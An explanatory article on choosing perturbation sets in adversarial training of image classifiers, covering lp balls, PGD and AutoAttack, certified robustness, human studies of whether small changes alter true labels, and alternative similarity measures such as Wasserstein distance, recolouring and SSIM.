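# Choosing perturbation sets for each example in adversarial training

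## What is a perturbation set, and how does adversarial training use it?

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, to keep its answer when someone deliberately alters the input slightly. An algorithm searches around each training example for an altered version on which the model does badly, and the model then learns from that version as well as, or instead of, the original. The inputs the algorithm is allowed to consider for an example make up that example's perturbation set, and whoever trains the model has to choose a rule for which inputs belong to it.

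Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the classic demonstration of the problem in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled correctly, and moved its pixel values up or down by 0.007, which matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person cannot tell the altered image from the original. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review of the field, GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

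Random noise of that size would almost certainly have done nothing. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), then moved the value one step in that direction. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, steps of size ε chosen this way shift the score by ε·m·n. No value changes by more than ε, but the combined effect grows with the number of inputs, and GoogLeNet takes about 150,000 per image.

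They also argued that a classifier should give the two pictures the same label. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so differences smaller than that should not affect the classifier's output.

### Writing the set down

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, define the perturbation set S(x) informally, as the inputs that people consider equivalent to x. An algorithm cannot search a set described like that, so researchers usually put a formula in its place, the ℓp ball:

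S(x) = { x + δ : ‖δ‖p ≤ ε }

Here δ is the change, ‖δ‖p is its size under the chosen norm, and ε is the radius, the largest size allowed. Most work on images uses either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one coordinate, or the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length.

The choice between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls matters because they allow different changes to an example. CIFAR-10, the field's usual test bed, contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, sorted into ten classes such as frog, truck and deer. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets all 3,072 numbers change at once, each by up to about 3% of the range. A change that uses the whole allowance has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, far outside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, the common setting for that norm. But the ℓ2 ball allows a single number to change by half the full range,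 which the ℓ∞ ball forbids, so neither set contains the other.

A threat model determines the perturbation set of every input. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) define this set as all valid inputs within distance ε of the original. For images, "valid" means that no pixel is darker than black or brighter than white. Researchers normally also assume that the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights.

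Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. For a fixed threat model, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs x for which it gives the correct answer at every point of S(x). Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because x itself belongs to S(x), and it can be much lower. On the leaderboard of RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust classifiers, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% clean accuracy but 0.0% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255.

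### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training replaces the loss at each example with the largest loss anywhere in its perturbation set:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max { L(θ, x′, yᵢ) : x′ ∈ S(xᵢ) }

The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation trains the model on whatever the attack finds. Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, trace this min-max form to work from 2015. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned it into the standard method. They favoured it because it defines a goal that doesn't depend on any particular attack. If the worst loss in every example's perturbation set is small enough, no permitted change to those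 examples can fool the model.

In the formula, every x′ in S(xᵢ) gets the original's label yᵢ, though nobody has checked that the label fits x′. Goodfellow and colleagues described this as replacing the human labeller with a heuristic one that copies labels from nearby points. Using a perturbation set therefore assumes that the true label (the one a competent human would give) is the same throughout the set, and the training data contain wrong labels wherever that assumption is false.

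Adversarial training takes the maximum loss over the perturbation set. Averaging over random points would take far less computation, but random changes mostly cancel out across the pixels, so a model can cope with nearly all of a set and still fail at the few points an attacker would choose. Goodfellow and colleagues tested training with random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25. Without any defence, their network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. Training with uniform random noise from the same range left the error at 90.4%, and training with noise that moved every pixel by 0.25 in a random direction left it at 86.2%. Training on the attacked digits reduced it to 17.9%.

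### One attack, worked through on two pixels

For a deep network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly at a useful scale. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one update:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L) )

The gradient ∇L shows how the loss responds to each pixel, the sign keeps only the direction, and α is the step size. Π is the projection. It moves any point that has left S(x) back to the nearest point inside. (The name says descent, but the attack climbs the loss.)

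Suppose an image has two pixels, and a model computes the score 5x₁ − 4x₂ + 1.4. It predicts A when the score is positive and B otherwise, and a logistic function turns the score into the probability of A. The training example is (0.60, 0.95) with true label A, the ℓ∞ radius is 0.10, and the step size is 0.07. The first pixel may range from 0.50 to 0.70. The radius would allow the second to range from 0.85 to 1.05, but pixel values cannot exceed 1.00. The loss rises when the first pixel darkens and the second brightens, so each step subtracts 0.07 from the first pixel and adds 0.07 to the second.

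| | Before projection | After projection | Score | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.60, 0.95) | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Step 1 | (0.53, 1.02) | (0.53, 1.00) | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Step 2 | (0.46, 1.07) | (0.50, 1.00) | −0.10 | 0.48 |

After two steps, the model predicts B. A third step would end at the same corner, which is the worst point in the set. The score at the worst point reaches zero at a radius of 0.08, so the model is robust on this example at a radius of 0.07 but not at 0.10. The distance from the example to the decision boundary, here 0.08, is called the model's margin at that example.

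In the outer step, training keeps the label A for the point (0.50, 1.00) and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss there. One gradient update with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the score function to roughly 5.03x₁ − 3.95x₂ + 1.45, which gives a score of about +0.02 at this corner. The corner is still the worst point in the set, so the model now classifies every point in the set as A.

In a linear model like this one, the sign of the gradient gives the direction of the worst corner. A deep network's loss can have many local peaks, and PGD may stop at one that isn't the highest. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random positions around individual images, and found many separate peaks of very similar height. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the best a gradient-based attack can do on such networks, though they concede that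 an isolated higher peak could still exist. Taking only one step is riskier. Networks they trained on one-step attacks with a large radius resisted those attacks but had no robustness to PGD.

### What a robustness figure means

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network with seven PGD steps of 2/255 inside a radius of 8/255, starting each attack from a random point in the set. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. The three attacks used the same threat model and differed only in the effort put into them. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on examples where this one failed.

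A weak or badly tuned attack makes the bound very loose, and for years this happened often. Croce and Hein particularly blame ordinary PGD's fixed step size and its usual cross-entropy loss. Scaling up a model's output scores doesn't change its decisions, but when the scores are very large, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic and the attack stalls.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the model. They ran the ensemble on more than 50 models from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, with a drop of more than 10% for 13 models. AutoAttack remains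 the standard tool, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes.

Croce and Hein rightly offered AutoAttack only as a minimum test. RobustBench lists one defence with 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack but 7.40% under two of the same four attacks, Square Attack with 30 restarts and one of the PGD versions.

Certified robustness is a proof that no input in the stated set changes the prediction, so it also holds against attacks not yet invented. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs with a correct prediction and such a proof, is a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one small network from 2020, RobustBench lists 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is an upper bound, so the true figure lies between the two. That network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The top network on the same leaderboard has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under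 attack, with no proof listed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks models by attack because certificates often severely understate robustness, especially for models not trained for certification.

### The choices behind a set

Defining a perturbation set means choosing a distance, how far the set extends, and whether either can depend on the example. Besides ℓp norms, researchers have used rotations, colour shifts and distances between a network's internal representations.

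The size of a perturbation set has rough lower and upper limits. An 8-bit image file cannot represent changes smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range. At the other extreme, Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the range can turn any image uniform grey, leaving a classifier nothing to distinguish. Choosing a size between these limits takes a good deal of judgement and is now partly habit. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues say they took their radii from earlier literature, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same.

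Most work skips the third decision and uses one distance and one radius for every image in the dataset. On CIFAR-10, these are generally ℓ∞ and 8/255. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust models in RobustBench's category for that setting and 20 in the ℓ2 category. The 98 models had a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. New work still uses 8/255 as the default attack radius, as in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

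Nothing in the min-max objective requires a common radius. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, give each training example a radius of its own, so that the inner search runs over

S(xᵢ) = { xᵢ + δ : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ εᵢ }

with εᵢ in place of ε. Their motive was the clean accuracy that a single large radius can cost. In their main CIFAR-10 comparison they still attack every test image at 8/255, whatever radii they used in training. The perturbation sets that shape a model and the ones that measure it can thus be different, and a robust accuracy figure refers only to the second kind.

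## When does a changed input stop being the same example?

Adversarial training copies an example's label to every other point in its perturbation set, so the set should contain only inputs that still count as the same example. Researchers have judged this in three ways. By visibility, a changed input is the same example if people can't see the change. By label, it is the same example if its true label hasn't changed, however obvious the alteration. By the attacker's means, what counts is whether someone trying to fool the system could really make the change. These criteria often disagree:

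| Change | Can people miss it? | Is the true label the same? | Could the attacker make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping a pirated broadcast of a boxing match | No | Yes | Yes |
| Putting a bag over a stop sign | No | No | Yes |
| Moving every pixel of a car camera's image by 1/255 | Yes | Yes | Not if they can only reach the sign |

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that security research should start from what the attacker can do. A pirate streaming a pay-per-view match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. Cropping the picture or filming it off a television may be enough, and viewers will tolerate the change. A spammer can design a picture from scratch, so it doesn't have to stay close to an original. Malware has to run, but its appearance doesn't matter.

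Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real system whose attackers would need to keep their changes imperceptible to people, and found no compelling case. For example, someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Yet the researchers counted well over fifty recent papers on defences that gave the attacker a randomly drawn input and allowed only small changes to it, as measured by an ℓp norm.

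This complaint is fair against papers that promise security. It has less force when the aim is to train a classifier to see roughly as people do, which doesn't require an attacker. For the min-max objective, the label matters most, because training gives the original label to every changed input. Knowing what attackers can do helps to decide which changes are worth covering, but a change that alters the true label doesn't belong in the set, however easily an attacker could make it. If a bag covers a stop sign, for example, "stop sign" is no longer the right answer for an image classifier, and the car needs some other way to handle the situation.

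Requiring a change to be invisible is usually stricter than requiring it to preserve the label, but visibility is hard to define. Gilmer and colleagues point out that whether people notice a change depends on how long they look and whether they want to find a difference. ℓp norms are also poor measures of visibility. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change in any ℓp norm.

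It isn't clear that changes within even the usual 8/255 ball are imperceptible. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, say only that such limits often make a change imperceptible. A survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked people to spot altered images, and used a picture at 8/255 to show them what a highly perturbed image looks like. Changes made by attacks with no norm limit are easier to see. In *SCOOTER* (2025), a study with more than 30,000 crowd-sourced ratings, people easily told these altered images from authentic ones, although earlier papers had called such attacks imperceptible.

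Small changes also add up. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an error in other researchers' attack code that shows this by accident. Each round of the attack started from the previous round's output and stayed within 8/255 of it. After 20 rounds the total change could reach 160/255, and the noise was plain to see. An image can look the same as the one before it at every step and still end up looking different from the original, so every change in a perturbation set has to be measured from the original example.

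### Stability and correctness

Researchers define an adversarial example in two ways, which agree only when every input in the perturbation set S(x) has the same true label. Let f be the classifier, y the label of x, and h\*(x′) the true label of a changed input x′.

- Stability definition: x′ in S(x) is adversarial if f(x′) ≠ y.
- Correctness definition: x′ in S(x) is adversarial if f(x′) ≠ h\*(x′).

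Robust accuracy and the min-max objective both use the stability definition because it lets PGD compare each prediction with a stored label. Under the correctness definition, a person would have to label every point the attack tries.

Suppose the task is to sort grey squares into dark and light, and the true boundary lies at a brightness of 0.50. A training example has brightness 0.48 and the label "dark". With a radius of 0.03, its perturbation set runs from 0.45 to 0.51. A perfect classifier labels a square at 0.505 "light". This is correct but differs from the training example's label, so the stability definition counts it as a failure. A classifier that switches from dark to light at 0.52 wrongly labels the same square "dark", but the definition counts it as robust.

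Adversarial training on this example would therefore tend to make a perfect classifier worse. If the data also contain a square of brightness 0.51 labelled "light", its perturbation set runs from 0.48 to 0.54. The two sets overlap, so no classifier can be robust on both examples.

In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) formalize the correctness definition. They call a change adversarial only if the new input is still valid, its true label is the same as before, and the classifier gets it wrong, so a perfect classifier has no adversarial changes. They also state that robust accuracy, as they and most others define it, compares f(x′) with the label of x and so measures stability. Requiring more stability than the task allows makes the classifier give wrong answers.

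Their definition doesn't cover one kind of error. When the classifier that switches at 0.52 labels the 0.505 square dark, its answer is wrong, but the change isn't adversarial in their sense because the true label has changed. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this an invariance adversarial example, meaning that the true label changes but the prediction doesn't. A classifier that makes many such errors has excessive invariance.

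### Digits that change class inside the ball

This matters in practice if the balls that researchers use contain inputs with a new true label, and on MNIST they do. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed this in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), and Tramèr and colleagues, largely the same team, extended the study a year later.

They built the altered digits without using any classifier. For a handwritten 8, for example, the algorithm took all training images of other digits and applied rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 6 pixels, and some shearing and resizing. It then picked the version closest to the 8, perhaps a 3. The next step depended on the norm.

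For the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many pixels change, the algorithm found the pixels where the 8 and the 3 differed substantially and grouped them into clusters. Some clusters matter, such as the strokes that close the loops of the 8, and others are incidental. The algorithm applied different combinations of clusters to the 8 and used a generative model to pick the result that looked most like a real digit. Successful images differed from the original in about 26 of 784 pixels on average. For the ℓ∞ norm, the algorithm moved every pixel of the original towards the target digit, as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

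Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. Tramèr and colleagues counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label.

| Change to the digit | Images with a new label, according to people |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automatic | 55% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |

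The 55% and 21% are probably a little high for a 70% rule. Jacobsen and colleagues give those percentages in the table of their 2019 version, but their text reports 48 and 14 relabelled images out of 100 under that rule. The percentages in the table would fit a count based on the most common answer. Either way, a substantial minority of the automatic changes worked, and the hand-made changes show that the automatic method missed many possibilities at radius 0.4.

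Robust models did badly on the digits that people had relabelled. At radius 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained at that radius never did. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger radii agreed with people less often on these digits, and even those trained with radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

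However, the comparison at 0.3 uses few images, and in the 2019 version the undefended network also missed all of the relabelled ℓ∞ digits. The trend across training radii is better evidence that adversarial training causes the problem.

A proof of robustness doesn't stop a model from mislabeling a digit that has been changed into a different one. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the model keeps the original label even when the digit has become something else.

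Reducing the radius solves only part of this problem. For each input x there is a smallest change that gives it a new true label, and Tramèr and colleagues write its size as ε\*(x). If the radius is larger than ε\*(x), the set contains a wrongly labelled input, and if it is smaller, the set leaves out larger changes that keep the true label. Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a rose hip. Random noise with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255 leaves the rose hip recognisable. A different change of the same size turns the picture into another class, so no ℓ∞ radius can include the noise and exclude that change.

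The value of ε\*(x) also varies between examples. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than others (a 1 can be changed into a convincing 7 or 4), and warned that it may be difficult to set a consistent radius for all the data.

Choosing a better distance does not easily solve this problem, because every practical distance will be wrong for some inputs. Suppose a distance always placed inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different labels. Given one labelled example of each class, anyone could then classify a new input perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues use this argument to prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

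### Attacked photographs at 8/255

MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and a radius of 0.3 is almost ten times the 8/255 usually used for CIFAR-10 photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, but that is about three times the usual radius.

The best evidence at 8/255 comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained the top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and AutoAttack defeated it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled these altered images and rated their confidence, then did the same with the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the altered images.

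An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most raters made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had added features of a bird, a deer or a dog. The rest no longer showed anything clear.

Bartoldson and colleagues use these ratings to estimate that people would average 90.46% accuracy on the whole benchmark if they got all 7,371 of the other attacked images right. Separately, the team fitted curves to the results of networks of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. The curves level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power and ideal synthetic training images.

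Counting the 727 invalid images gives a similar figure more directly. A classifier that judges images as people do can't be expected to give these images their original labels, which leaves about 92.7% of the test set.

These results depend on three raters from one research group. Their average accuracy on the unaltered versions of these photographs was well below 100%, so some of the "invalid" images may have been hard to read before the attack. The ceiling could also be lower, because the attack targeted one particular network, and a search aimed at human perception might find label-changing versions of more test images. The assumption that people classify the other 7,371 images correctly is also generous.

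About 90% seems a reasonable working estimate of the highest robust accuracy a classifier can reach while agreeing with people. A classifier could score higher by keeping the original label on images that people now read differently, as the certified MNIST model did, although Bartoldson and colleagues describe perfect robustness as impossible. A score far above 90% at 8/255 would therefore be a reason to suspect excessive invariance.

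Current networks are far from that point. Invalid images account for 7.3 of the 26.3 percentage points that the best network loses under attack, and the other 19 are mistakes on images that the raters could still recognise. Removing the invalid images raises its robust accuracy only from 73.71% to 79.49%.

Perturbations can also make an image's class ambiguous during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that could pass for either a dog or a horse after the ten PGD steps they use in training. The network is still trained to label it a horse. They give only this one example and don't estimate how common such cases are.

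If label changes occur at the standard radius, the field took so long to notice partly because of which networks researchers attacked. Earlier experiments cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that people were easier to fool with images made against robust networks. Images made against ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look. The perturbation ball is the same in both cases, but an ordinary network fails on patterns that mean nothing to people, so an attack can succeed without making the image look like a different class.

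Fort reports something similar for a classifier that combines predictions from many layers of one network. He showed a lecture audience two images attacked within 8/255, a house that the classifier labeled a road and a sea that it labeled a mountain. The audience mostly agreed with the classifier when given a short list of classes. This is weak evidence because it rests on two selected images and an informal show of opinion, but it is consistent with the CIFAR-10 study.

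Others still assume the opposite. Salvatore, Fort and colleagues write that the changes that fool neural networks don't fool humans, and they measure robust accuracy at 8/255 using the stability definition. They state this claim about humans as background and didn't test it on people. It is broadly right for ordinary networks, but the ratings of Bartoldson and colleagues contradict it for the most robust ones. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) notes that researchers haven't yet used the established methods for measuring human perception to study much larger changes that leave a model's answer the same.

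### When people disagree about the label

The correctness definition assumes that every input has a true label. Muthukumar and colleagues assume a function that gives each input exactly one. Tramèr and colleagues add a category for inputs that nobody could label, which covers pure noise but not a picture that half the raters call a horse and half call a dog. Such pictures are common near a boundary between classes. In the MNIST study, no label reached 70% agreement for 18 of the 100 digits with ℓ0 changes, whereas all forty people agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits.

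In a larger study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one classifier labeled a picture a lion and the other labeled it a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten answers per picture.

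Pairs of people agreed 81.3% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, so about a fifth of the paired answers conflicted. Seventeen other robust classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time. This suggests that people's judgements remain fairly consistent on pictures where robust classifiers go wrong. These pictures don't lie in a small ball around a photograph, so the results don't measure how often an attack at 8/255 changes a label.

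A "true label" in these studies therefore depends on a voting rule, and the choice of rule affects the results. The number of relabelled ℓ0 digits is 48 or 55 depending on how one counts. On CIFAR-10, one confident person could make an image count as valid even if the other three raters got it wrong, so a simple majority rule would have found more than 727 invalid images. The format of the question also matters. Fort's audience chose from a short list and the raters in the study by Reznik and colleagues had only two options, so the results don't show who couldn't tell.

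Bartoldson and colleagues remove disputed images from the benchmark. The equivalent in training would be to end an example's perturbation set where agreement among people drops below some level. With a 90% cut-off, few training labels would be wrong, but the model would not be trained on images that a smaller majority of people still recognise. A cut-off just above half would include those images, but it would also train the model to answer "horse" with full confidence where nearly half of the raters see a dog.

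## Which measures of similarity can define the set?

Adversarial training needs a measure of similarity that a computer can evaluate at every attack step, because it produces far too many altered images for people to judge. For example, 100 passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with ten attack steps per image, produce about 50 million altered images. PGD also needs a way to project onto the set that the measure defines.

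### ℓp norms

For p of 1 or more, the norm of a change δ is

‖δ‖p = ( Σᵢ |δᵢ|^p )^(1/p)

and ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows. Projection is easy for the two usual norms. For ℓ∞, the attack clips each coordinate, as in the two-pixel example, and for ℓ2 it shrinks δ to length ε.

The weakness of these norms is that they compare each pixel only with the pixel in the same place in the original. For example, a black 32 by 32 colour image might have a white vertical line, one pixel wide, from top to bottom. Each pixel has three colour values, so the line consists of 96 values equal to 1.

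| Change | Values changed | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the line one pixel to the right | 192 | 13.9 | 1 |
| Erase the line | 96 | 9.8 | 1 |
| Change every value by 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.7 | 0.03 |

In an image of a thin line on a blank background, shifting the line sideways by its own width is barely noticeable. Yet erasing the line is a smaller change in ℓp distance for every finite p, and an equal change in ℓ∞. Any ℓp ball around the original image that contains the shifted line therefore also contains the blank image.

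Slightly rotating and shifting a photograph can also move it far from the original in ℓp distance. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured this distance for two CIFAR-10 images that were misclassified after such a change, a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. The altered images were at least 15.83 from the originals in ℓ2 and at least 0.87 in ℓ∞, where the largest possible distances are 55.43 and 1.

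Inputs from different classes can also be close together. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives the example of a 7 and a 9 from MNIST that are 3.21 apart in ℓ2. Changing each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.25 produces an image more than twice as far from the original, at a distance of 7, but the digit normally stays legible.

Weighted norms, which count changes to some coordinates more heavily, help most with tabular data, where each column has its own unit. They don't solve the problem that the size of change needed to alter the correct label varies between examples.

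### Testing the norms on people

Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 participants, one study for each of the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Each participant labelled 25 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, choosing from ten classes. One group saw unaltered images and a second saw images altered to fool a network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained. A third group saw images altered by a similar amount but in ways meant to confuse people as well.

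| Norm and size of change | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered to fool the network | Accuracy, altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The ℓ2 distance of these changes is twelve times the common CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5, and the ℓ∞ distance is about three times 8/255, so the table doesn't show that labels change at the usual settings. Comparing the last two columns is more useful, because people read one set of images far better than the other even though the changes were the same size or nearly so.

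Sharif and colleagues suggest setting a separate limit for each image, though they note that this would need an automatic method. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether separate limits would be enough. They hypothesized that some ℓp norm predicts when people notice a change, with a threshold that may differ between images. If so, all versions of an image that look only just different from it should be the same distance from it under that norm.

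The study recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Each participant altered pictures of a panda, a macaw and a cat, changing each picture in ten ways by pressing an arrow key until the change was just noticeable. Two of the ten changes came from attacks on Inception V3, an image classifier. The other eight brightened or darkened chosen pixels by equal steps.

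The thresholds differed widely. For the cat, the median ℓ∞ change that people noticed was 35 (on a scale of 0 to 255) in a box of 8 by 12 pixels but only 12 in a box of 101 by 101. Another comparison rules out every ℓp norm. An alteration that changes s values by the same amount a has an ℓp norm of a·s^(1/p), so if any such norm measured visibility, two alterations with the same s would become visible at the same a. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values of the cat picture, and people noticed the change at a median of 62 when the values were scattered at random but at 37 when they were around the eyes.

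The study used only three pictures, but one clear counterexample is enough to reject a hypothesis about all pictures. Giving each example its own radius therefore can't make an ℓp ball match what people notice, because the right radius also depends on the direction of the change. Sen and colleagues tested only whether people could see the changes, not whether the changes altered the true label.

### Moving the picture and moving its brightness

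Rotations and translations need no distance between images. The rule limits an angle θ and two shifts u and v:

S(x) = { T(x; θ, u, v) : |θ| ≤ θmax, |u| ≤ umax, |v| ≤ vmax }

where T turns and shifts the image. The set has only three dimensions, so an attacker can try a fine grid of possibilities. With 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, the grid has 775 images. Projection means clipping three numbers.

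This set contains the shifted line and leaves out the blank image, but it also leaves out any noise, even a change of 1/255 to one pixel. A large enough rotation also turns a 6 into a 9. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models trained against ℓ∞ changes are still vulnerable to small rotations and translations. More general spatial attacks move each pixel by its own small amount, keeping the movements of neighbouring pixels similar.

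Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, treats brightness as material to be carried from one pixel to another:

W(x, x′) = min over π of Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ

Here πᵢⱼ is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j, and cᵢⱼ is how far apart the two pixels are. The plan π must use all the brightness of x and produce exactly x′. If the total brightness is scaled to 1, moving the white line by one pixel gives a distance of 1. In this basic form, no plan can erase the line, because the total brightness must stay the same.

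For the same reason, the set excludes a slight brightening of the whole picture. It can also include images of a different class, since moving a little brightness a short way may close the top of a 4 and make it look like a 9. Computing the distance and projecting onto the set each require solving an optimisation problem. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) handle the projection with Sinkhorn iterations, a fast approximate method for such problems.

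Sen and colleagues also tested an earth mover's distance and found that it didn't predict when people noticed a change. Their version treats each image as a one-dimensional histogram, so the result is weak evidence about distances that measure how brightness moves across a two-dimensional picture.

### Recolouring

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, apply one function f to every pixel:

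(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

The ReColorAdv attack recolours an image so that pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. This largely preserves edges and shading, so colours can change more than they could under independent pixel noise before the change becomes obvious. The attack stores the new colours for a grid of points in colour space and interpolates between them. One constraint limits how far any colour can move. A second requires similar colours to move in similar directions, so that if green becomes lighter, yellow-green does too. The attack enforces the first by clipping and the second only through a penalty in its objective.

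ReColorAdv reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 3.0% accuracy. Converting the images to greyscale first lowered accuracy both with and without the attack, so it did not work as a defence.

Recolouring alone can't add noise, because f maps identical pixels to the same colour. Laidlaw and Feizi combine recolouring with a small ℓ∞ change, and they prove that the combined set contains images that neither set contains alone. Suppose an image has two grey pixels, 0.80 and 0.40, and that recolouring may scale the whole image by up to 10% while noise may change each pixel by up to 0.03. Scaling can give (0.88, 0.44), and adding noise can then give (0.91, 0.41). Noise alone can't produce this image because the first pixel has changed by 0.11, and scaling alone can't because the two pixels have changed by different factors. A combined attack of this kind lowered an adversarially trained classifier's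 accuracy to 3.6%.

Recolouring is a poor choice where colour decides the class, as with ripe and unripe fruit. It is also not especially hard to see. In a later study, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi found that people noticed recolouring in 42% of image pairs at a medium setting, compared with 11% for ℓ∞ changes of 4/255.

### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows of two images. For each window it multiplies three factors, which compare average brightness, contrast (the spread of the pixel values) and structure (how closely the two patterns of light and dark correlate):

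SSIM = [(2μμ′ + C₁)/(μ² + μ′² + C₁)] · [(2σσ′ + C₂)/(σ² + σ′² + C₂)] · [(σₓₓ′ + C₃)/(σσ′ + C₃)]

Images x and x′ have means μ and μ′, standard deviations σ and σ′, and covariance σₓₓ′. Small constants C₁ to C₃ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1, so 1 − SSIM can serve as a distance. Adding the same small amount to every pixel lowers only the first factor, so a set based on SSIM can include uniformly brightened images.

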